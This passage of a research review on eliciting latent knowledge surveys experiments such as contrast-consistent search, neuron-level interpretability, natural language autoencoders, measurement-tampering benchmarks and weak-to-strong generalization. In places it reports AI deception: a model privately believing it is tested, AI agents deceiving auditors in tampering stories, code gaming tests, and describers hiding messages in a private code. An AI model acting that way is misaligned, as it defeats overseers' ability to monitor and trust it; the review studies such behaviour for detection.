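becomes negligible as $k$ grows. This covers every attacker, but only numbers drawn at random in a particular way. Plenty of large numbers are easy to factor, and that does the assumption no harm. It therefore resembles the demand about nearly every trained predictor more than the demand about every possible one, so a premise about typical networks wouldn't be too weak in principle.

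A representation hypothesis in the same style might run as follows. Let $T_n$ be a training procedure at scale $n$, $h_\theta(x)$ the activations of predictor $\theta$ in scene $x$, $c(x)$ the truth about a human concept in that scene, and $\mathcal{F}_k$ the functions of complexity at most $k$. Then

$$\Pr_{\theta \sim T_n}\Big[\exists f \in \mathcal{F}_k : \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(h_\theta(x)) = c(x)\big] \geq 1 - \delta\Big] \geq 1 - \varepsilon.$$

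To use this, a builder would have to specify the training procedure, the measure of complexity, the concepts, the allowed errors, and a distribution of scenes $D$ that includes tampering no viewer can detect. The builder would also need a way to recognise the right function, because "a human thinks the diamond is there" might satisfy a very similar statement. Nobody had supplied all this in 2021. The best-known claim, from Chris Olah and colleagues in 2020, was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions.

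| Test for a premise | Factoring is hard | Features are directions, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | Yes | No agreed definition of a feature |
| What would refute it | One fast algorithm | Unclear, since a failed probe may have looked for the wrong feature |
| Attempts to break it | Decades of public attacks, with a lot at stake | A few years of work, mostly collecting examples that fit |
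| Covers the case that matters | Yes, since the users generate the numbers | No, since nobody had a model with knowledge beyond its labellers' |

OthelloGPT later illustrated the difficulty of refutation. The first linear probes failed, which counted as evidence against linear storage until Nanda and colleagues probed for a different concept and found that linear probes worked. They were right to change the concept, but if researchers can always save a hypothesis this way, it is hard to attack the way cryptographers attack factoring.

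By these tests, the representation hypotheses of 2021 were promising empirical generalizations but did not qualify as hardness assumptions. An unconditional solution therefore shouldn't rest on them, but a conditional one could. Cryptographers routinely prove that a scheme is secure *if* some problem is hard, and let others attack the assumption. ARC came close to this when it agreed that its penalties should work if the right interpretation is simple, but it didn't state exactly how simple. Doing so would have given experimenters a definite target.

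A precisely stated assumption can still miss what goes wrong in practice. One commenter on Christiano's methodology asked why the history of cryptography hadn't made him more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano answered that even when a system has a proof of security, theorists can usually describe attacks the proof doesn't rule out, and that people mostly leave these gaps because they have other priorities. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where such analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

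Long-standing hardness assumptions can also turn out to be false. For decades computer scientists believed that no algorithm could find three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero in substantially fewer than $n^2$ steps (the 3SUM hypothesis), or find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network in substantially fewer than $n^3$. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on these hypotheses. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes both by lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. According to Vassilevska Williams's note on the write-up that month, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

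For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting overhead. The hypothesis was false as stated, but at that size it is still a good rough guide to the number of steps. The error is easy to calculate because the hypothesis specified an exponent. If researchers found that a network stores some fact in a slightly non-linear way, a builder who had assumed "features are directions" would have no comparable way to tell whether their strategy still worked.

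## Experiments on whether knowledge has a simple readable form (2022–2026)

Burns's case for treating truth as a simple, consistent feature came with an experiment. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels for which statements are true. If CCS worked, people might be able to use it on questions they couldn't answer themselves, where a reporter trained on human labels might start to imitate humans.

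### A search that needs no labels

CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with each answer. The researchers run the model on both versions and record the activations. They then subtract the average of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". A linear probe turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true: $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

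$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy it. The second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero, which rules out that probe, but a probe that labeled everything false would satisfy the second term but not the first. These invented outputs show why both terms are needed.

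| Probe's output for "Yes" and "No" | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so someone has to decide which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues described a way to do this, in principle, without labels, but in their evaluation they used whichever choice was more accurate on the test questions, so a probe could never score below 50%.

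They tested six language models on ten datasets covering review sentiment, text topic, logical entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. For comparison, they prompted each model for an answer, adjusting its responses so it chose the two options equally often. They also trained a linear probe on the correct labels as a ceiling.

| Model | Prompting | CCS | Linear probe with labels |
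|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The average gain over prompting is 4 points, but it would be a little under 2 without T5.

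Burns and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to ELK. They put wrongly answered questions before each real question, hoping that the model would imitate the mistakes. UnifiedQA's accuracy when prompted fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model gave more wrong answers while its activations still contained the right ones in an easily readable form. Most of the other models ignored the misleading examples, so this is evidence from a single model.

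These results support the middle grade of readability, in which one linear direction holds the answer. The labelled probe is probably better evidence for this than CCS, since its 83.7% accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers many answers that prompting doesn't. Some of that advantage may have come from the probe learning from the labels what each task required. The commenter who had debated Burns's theoretical argument was also not surprised that CCS could compete with prompting, because a model about to give an answer should have a clean feature very close to that answer. People knew the correct answer to every question, so the experiment could not show that the direction still tracks the truth on questions whose answers nobody can check.

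### Whatever stands out most

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out knowledge. Let $h$ be any property that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe for the truth, or for what a human viewer would believe, can't achieve a lower loss.

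The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can compute them or that training would find them. Both depend on how the model stores each property, so Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments to see which property training found in practice.

One experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The ordinary version of the text contains a review and a statement that its sentiment is positive or negative. The altered version first introduces Alice, an expert on the sentiment of reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, it gives Alice's opinion, positive or negative, which the researchers chose at random. The rest of the procedure was the same. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and also tried two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled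 data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering.

On the ordinary text, all three methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well. When the text included Alice's opinion, they predicted her opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly.

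Finding Alice's opinion is a small-scale version of the human simulator problem, because the search returned what someone in the text believes instead of what is true. However, Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probes might only have detected whether two words match, since the text contains "positive" or "negative" once for Alice's view and once for the proposed answer.

A further experiment fits this explanation less well. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and getting every company wrong on purpose, because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't give her answer for the last text, so there was no word to match. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, and the rest gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. The other two methods usually gave the right answer.

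Linear probes trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the results are not evidence that the truth was hard to read. In the first Alice experiment, the activations formed two large groups according to her opinion, and within each group they still separated by the sentiment of the review. The sentiment was there in a simple form, but nothing in the search favored it over a more prominent feature. The vault's owners would therefore still face the problem of getting labels.

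The consistency argument also seems to have contributed little to CCS's success. Principal component analysis ignores consistency but made similar predictions, which suggests that CCS succeeded mostly because it pairs each "Yes" with a "No". The results depended on the prompt as well. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally improved the results for Chinchilla, although a method that reads what a model knows shouldn't depend on such details.

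Burns had expected only a handful of features to behave like truth. Farquhar and colleagues expected more, because a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from tracking the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. They acknowledged that a future method might avoid the problem by using some other property of knowledge, but they expected simulated beliefs to have most such properties too.

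A later reviewer on the Alignment Forum concluded that CCS in its original form was not a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge. The reviewer still credited the work with showing that simple experiments could make progress, and thought the results made it more likely that some truth-like feature has a linear form on many simple datasets. The reviewer argued that only experiments can settle the quantitative question of how closely such features match the truth.

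### Neurons with one main job

CCS combines many activations into one direction. In ARC's easiest case, a single neuron holds the fact, but by 2022 few interpretability researchers expected individual neurons to match single concepts so neatly. The best-known counterexample was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers came to believe in superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. They turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of more interpretable features.

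In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons (here, the hidden units in a language model's MLP layers). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description using neurons can be as sparse as one using a sparse autoencoder's features. They used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons.

The most ambitious claim came that October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs (or "poles") separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by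 its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. On this account, many neurons that seem to respond to a random mixture of concepts started with one concept and spread to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised.

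Cammarata explains at length that the 90% figure depends on choices such as how to define "one thing" and how many weak activations to count. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and treats the score as a rough measure of how tidy a network is.

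The reception was divided. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know the main function of most parts of a model without being able to explain how the model produced a particular output.

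### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's colleagues followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic study of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strongest activations. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some had several unrelated roles.

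AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers checked the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- They replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones guessed from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that any such repair could achieve.
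- They used the description to write new text, which made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

These are much better tests than asking whether a description sounds right. For ELK, however, random text is an easy comparison. The owners could use the description "diamonds in a vault" to tell a passage about the SmartVault from a recipe, but not to tell whether the neuron responds to a diamond being there or to a viewer thinking it is.

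inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how well the result about weak activations extends to other models. This study covered 23 open models and asked how many neurons each needs to keep if its loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Every other family of ordinary, non-expert models showed the same pattern. The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the neurons kept in its own model becomes about 18% if one counts an expert that is always switched on. Cammarata's 90% concerns what individual neurons do, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

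The rising number matters even if every neuron has a perfect description. Someone trying to find out what a large model knows about a diamond could face hundreds of thousands of accurate labels for a single token. The labels would help them search for the relevant neurons, but they would still have to work out what those neurons imply in combination.

Each neuron in a model can also have one clear job without every fact having its own neuron. Suppose a predictor has neurons for glass, glare, things near the door and objects of a certain weight, and represents the theft only through a particular combination of them. No single neuron then represents the fact that the diamond is gone, and ARC's easiest case requires one that does. The Goodfire results are good evidence that a model's parts are readable, but much weaker evidence that each fact it represents is readable.

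### Facts spread over readable parts

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) addressed this more directly by examining what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. Part of the work came from the company's fellows program. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the strength of its activation, to the model's running state. The researchers translated these contributions into words and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

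One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Someone looking only at its inputs might conclude that it mixes religion with hacking, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers.

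Shone and Dunlap's finding about facts is the most relevant to ARC. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the fact didn't depend on a single neuron. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. They concluded that facts are spread out but still readable. This supports a looser claim than one neuron per fact, namely that a person could read the pieces and, with some work, recognise the fact they represent together. It doesn't settle whether a simple fixed formula would recover every such fact.

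The Jacobian lens, the tool that translates neurons into words, also has limits. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. The lens estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says later, and averages this over many pieces of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some of the text contributes very noisy estimates that spoil the average, and they built an improved version that mostly discards those estimates.

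A bigger concern for ELK is that the lens is designed to find concepts the model can report, which, according to Gurnee and colleagues, sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A predictor might use a fact about the camera only in that automatic processing, without ever being able to report it. The lens also describes everything in words that people already use, so it is poorly suited to variables that correspond to no human concept, which are the kind ARC worried about.

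Researchers also disagree about whether individual neurons are the right units. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe neurons as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context. They study another obstacle, which would remain even if people had found all the right features. A model sends its features through a limited number of channels, so two features that never interact in ordinary text can still have a strong connection between them that suggests a relationship.

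Christiano and colleagues had suggested telling a neuron for "there is a diamond" from one for "human thinks there is a diamond" by their relationships to other neurons. This is harder if some of the strong connections mean nothing. Turner and colleagues studied a model with only one layer, so it is less clear how much this matters in large models.

In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead. The model then has latent knowledge, although here the researchers knew the facts in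 advance. Readable encodings can change under training pressure, so a reading that works on one version of a model may fail on a later one.

### Putting activations into words

A more direct way to read a model's activations is to train another model to describe them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two copies of the model under study. The first, $V$, takes a list of activations $h$ and writes a description in ordinary language. The second, $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Reinforcement learning trains both so that

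$$R(V(h)) \approx h.$$

The method needs no human labels, because the original activations provide the score. The researchers applied it to three Claude models. During the safety audit of one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

The design is very close to the most common idea among the winners of ARC's 2022 contest, and ARC's objection about hidden messages applies here too. Reconstruction rewards descriptions that carry information, whatever code the two models use for it. If $V$ wrote "stolen" whenever the diamond was safe and "safe" whenever it was stolen, and $R$ had learned to read the words that way, $R$ would recover the activations exactly as well as if the words had their usual meanings.

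Fraser-Taliente and colleagues said that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. The descriptions probably stay close to ordinary English because both copies start out as a working language model, which already uses words like "stolen" in their ordinary sense. This starting point seems to be enough in practice, but ARC would have asked what happens if training continues for long enough, or if a private code is slightly more efficient than English.

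The researchers therefore relied on other checks. They tested whether the descriptions revealed things a reader could infer from the conversation, such as a user's occupation, and found that they became more informative as training went on. They compared their case studies with the results of other interpretability techniques. They also ran an automated test in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents with the comparison tools, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

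Of everything these experiments looked for, the hidden belief about being tested comes closest to a fact without a human label. No one could look up whether Claude believed it, so the researchers had to infer the answer from several kinds of indirect evidence. But the question was easy to understand, and people already suspected that models might have such beliefs. In the test with the misaligned model, the people who built it knew the answer from the start.

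The result is fairly weak evidence about the form of the knowledge. A probe with a few thousand weights can recover only what is already simple to read, but each of these describers is as large as the model it describes. A describer given a model's activations for the vault's video might infer that a lens looks tampered with, even if the model had not. The result therefore belongs at the loosest grade of readability, if it belongs on the scale at all.

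Developers may come to depend on such tools before anyone has settled these questions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, people have to learn more from its activations.

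### Models that learned from people

Apart from some image models that Cammarata studied, all these results come from language models, which are a favourable case for finding readable representations. A language model learns from text that people wrote using human concepts. A model that tracks whether a character is lying, or whether a diamond is in a safe, will predict the next word better, so training rewards it for forming those concepts, whatever else it learns. It also has to output human words, so at least some of its internal variables must connect to them in a usable way.

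ARC's predictor differs because its training on video contains no descriptions of diamonds or robbers. That training doesn't penalise it for using variables that no person would recognise, as long as it predicts pixels well. A natural language autoencoder for this predictor would also lack its most useful ingredient, because a copy of a video predictor can't produce English.

Cammarata studied image models, which don't read text. After some ordinary improvements to an early image-recognition network, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were readable too. Where a small version might have one neuron for cars, a larger one might have separate neurons for several kinds of car. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried that larger models will stop using human concepts, because the larger versions here had finer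 concepts that were still recognisable. But networks of this type learn to sort pictures into categories that people chose and labelled, so human concepts shape their training too.

CCS and the neuron studies of 2026 used models trained on human text or human labels. OthelloGPT learned without either, which makes it closer to ARC's concern. An even closer experiment would use a system that also knows things people don't.

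It is also uncertain whether the Goodfire results hold in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the studies but pointed out that interpretability was originally meant partly to explain what models do in situations unlike their training data. Goodfire checked its descriptions mostly against ordinary text. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the same techniques work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are not public, although testingthewaters thought at least some of the work would carry over.

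Researchers need known answers to score a method, so they can't measure its accuracy on questions that nobody can answer. Instead, they can withhold known answers from the method during training, as Burns and colleagues did, or plant a secret in a model and see whether someone else finds it. They can also train a probe only on questions that are easy for people, then test it on harder ones whose answers they have withheld.

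## Experiments on whether trained systems copy their supervisors' errors (2023–2026)

Even if a model stores the truth in a readable form, training still has to produce a reporter that reads it. ARC showed that a reporter could instead learn to say what a human would believe, since both kinds of reporter can have the same training loss, but it did not show how often this would happen. In 2023 three groups published experiments in which a system could either track the truth or copy an unreliable source.

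### Reading the truth from a model that answers wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" does. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so a model answering as Bob calls 23 + 45 = 78 correct and 23 + 45 = 68 wrong. The researchers produced 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

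They then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to detect either one. Bob's prompts show which one it learned, because there the two can differ. This is a small version of the problem with ARC's two reporters, which fit the training data equally well. In the hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

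The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

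The probes mostly found the truth, but their success depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting the model's output. Mallen and colleagues used a rule that picks an early layer using only Alice's data. But they proposed the rule partly because middle layers had generalised better in their own results, and the vault's owners would have no such results.

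Training without labels, as contrast-consistent search (CCS) does, didn't help. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, as its designers intended. On one model, varying the wording of the prompts also cut its score from 67% to roughly zero, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%.

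The researchers also tried detecting anomalies instead of recovering the answer. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged any input that produced an unusual pattern. Without any examples of Bob's behaviour, the best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. This might be enough for a vault owner, since ARC only needed the reporter to indicate that something was wrong.

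These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The models learned the correct answers from labels and needed them for every prompt with Alice in it, so training favored keeping the truth in an accessible form. Bob's errors follow simple rules, such as checking whether a sentence contains a negation. A human simulator would have to reproduce a person's whole understanding of the world, and no probe in this experiment could have learned anything like that.

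Later work has hidden the knowledge more thoroughly. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, but they recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. They call this a proof of concept. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of a separate reader, and this persona can draw directly on the model's internal state.

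### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a much closer analogue of ARC's vault. The vault is a Python list that initially contains a "Diamond" object. Short pieces of code act as a robber and a protector, and three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description includes the word "Diamond". In a tampered example, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness stays behind, and other code overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements come out positive.

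The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones, which made it the equivalent of ARC's predictor. They also used a "trusted" set of simple examples in which no tampering occurs, so the measurements match the truth. A classifier trained on this set could learn either to detect the diamond or to predict that all the measurements will be positive. The researchers then tested whether the classifier could distinguish real successes from fake ones on harder code, where both produce the same measurements.

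One of the better techniques, which Christiano helped create, relies on partly successful tampering. If the sensors disagree, somebody has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish those cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the sensors agree. They hoped that fully successful tampering would look similar inside the model to partly successful tampering.

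Results varied a lot over the four datasets:

- On the diamond code, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers.
- On stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than guessing, so they tended to rate the deceptions above the real successes.
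- On a very artificial task about edits to a text, the tampering probe beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth.
- On programs that might pass their tests without being correct, nothing beat the baselines. An example is a function for adding two numbers that returns twice the first, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Roger and colleagues pointed out that the last two datasets contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind. They weren't sure whether this explained the poor results or whether the techniques had a more general weakness. If the lack of such examples is the explanation, the techniques would probably also do poorly in ARC's vault scenario, because the competent robber attempts a theft only when it will leave no clue. The researchers also used fixed examples and did not let an AI search for tampering that their detectors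 would miss.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In both of these studies, the probes could learn from correct labels on easy cases. OpenAI tested what happens when the labels themselves are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the AI that knows more. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured

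$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the large model fine-tuned on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
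|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | About 25% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student; often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors; above 40% for some pairs of similar size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
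| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies, without the preferences: roughly 10–20% more of the gap |

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, which is evidence against the claim that training on flawed labels simply produces a copy of the supervisor. But students did copy some errors, since they often agreed with their supervisors at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' own accuracy. If a supervisor answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 75, at least 15 of their shared answers must be wrong.

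Copying also grew during training. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. On the language benchmarks, stopping each run at its most accurate point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but the researchers could identify that point only by checking the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theory, deriving bounds on the student's error that depend on the supervisor's quality and warning against training the student for too long.

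Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models. The experiment could therefore understate how readily models would copy human errors. Pretraining does little to teach a large language model how a small one goes wrong, but it includes an enormous amount of text by people, so the model may easily predict human mistakes, which is the skill the human simulator needs. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and noted that their models had probably seen much of the relevant knowledge in human writing, which may have made it unusually easy to elicit.

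The study also measured how easily correct answers could be read from the model's activations. On a subset of the language benchmarks, a linear probe trained on correct answers reached 72% accuracy on the large model's final activations, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the weak labels, a new linear probe trained on correct answers reached 78%. A model can therefore repeat some of its supervisor's errors while its activations become more informative about the right answer, though the final probe still needed correct labels to find it.

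### Letting the model label its own data

If human labels teach human errors, developers could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself. Each candidate set $D$ gets the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

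The sum is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the rest, which should happen if the labels follow a single concept that the model has learned. $I(D)$ counts simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises them one at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

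| Task | Fine-tuned on supplied labels | Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not given |

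The third row is the one where ICM beat human supervision. The crowdworkers' training data had one person's label per example, while the test used the majority view of four people. The result therefore shows that ICM can beat noisy human labels at predicting what people agree on, not that it can detect something people can't. The last row comes closer to showing that. The human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the model could pick up clues in the posts that the annotators missed, and the researchers could check its answers because the bloggers had stated their own gender.

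The method also worked at a larger scale. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues about the same project, reported that a chat assistant built from Claude 3.5 Haiku without human labels beat one trained with them. In the paper's version of the comparison, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants were level on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Other Claude models scored the assistants in both comparisons.

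Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their algorithm, ICM, fail. They labeled whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. It can elicit only concepts that are already prominent in the model, and it struggles with long inputs because it has to fit many examples into a prompt.

Labels could also be coherent but follow the wrong concept, which would be more worrying for ELK. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to opinion surveys, where the right label is whatever answer a particular group would give. On one international survey, a model prompted with ICM's labels was 71.7% accurate, compared with 71.2% when prompted with the real answers. There was no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. So a search for coherence can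 recover what people believe about as well as it recovers what is true. In the vault example, "what a viewer would conclude" is probably a very coherent concept.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used CCS, several other probes, and a relative of ICM that needs less compute and that earlier work had found to produce similarly accurate labels. Some of the probes used no labels, and others learned from labels on a much easier task.

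Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. On political statements, where the target was factual correctness, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

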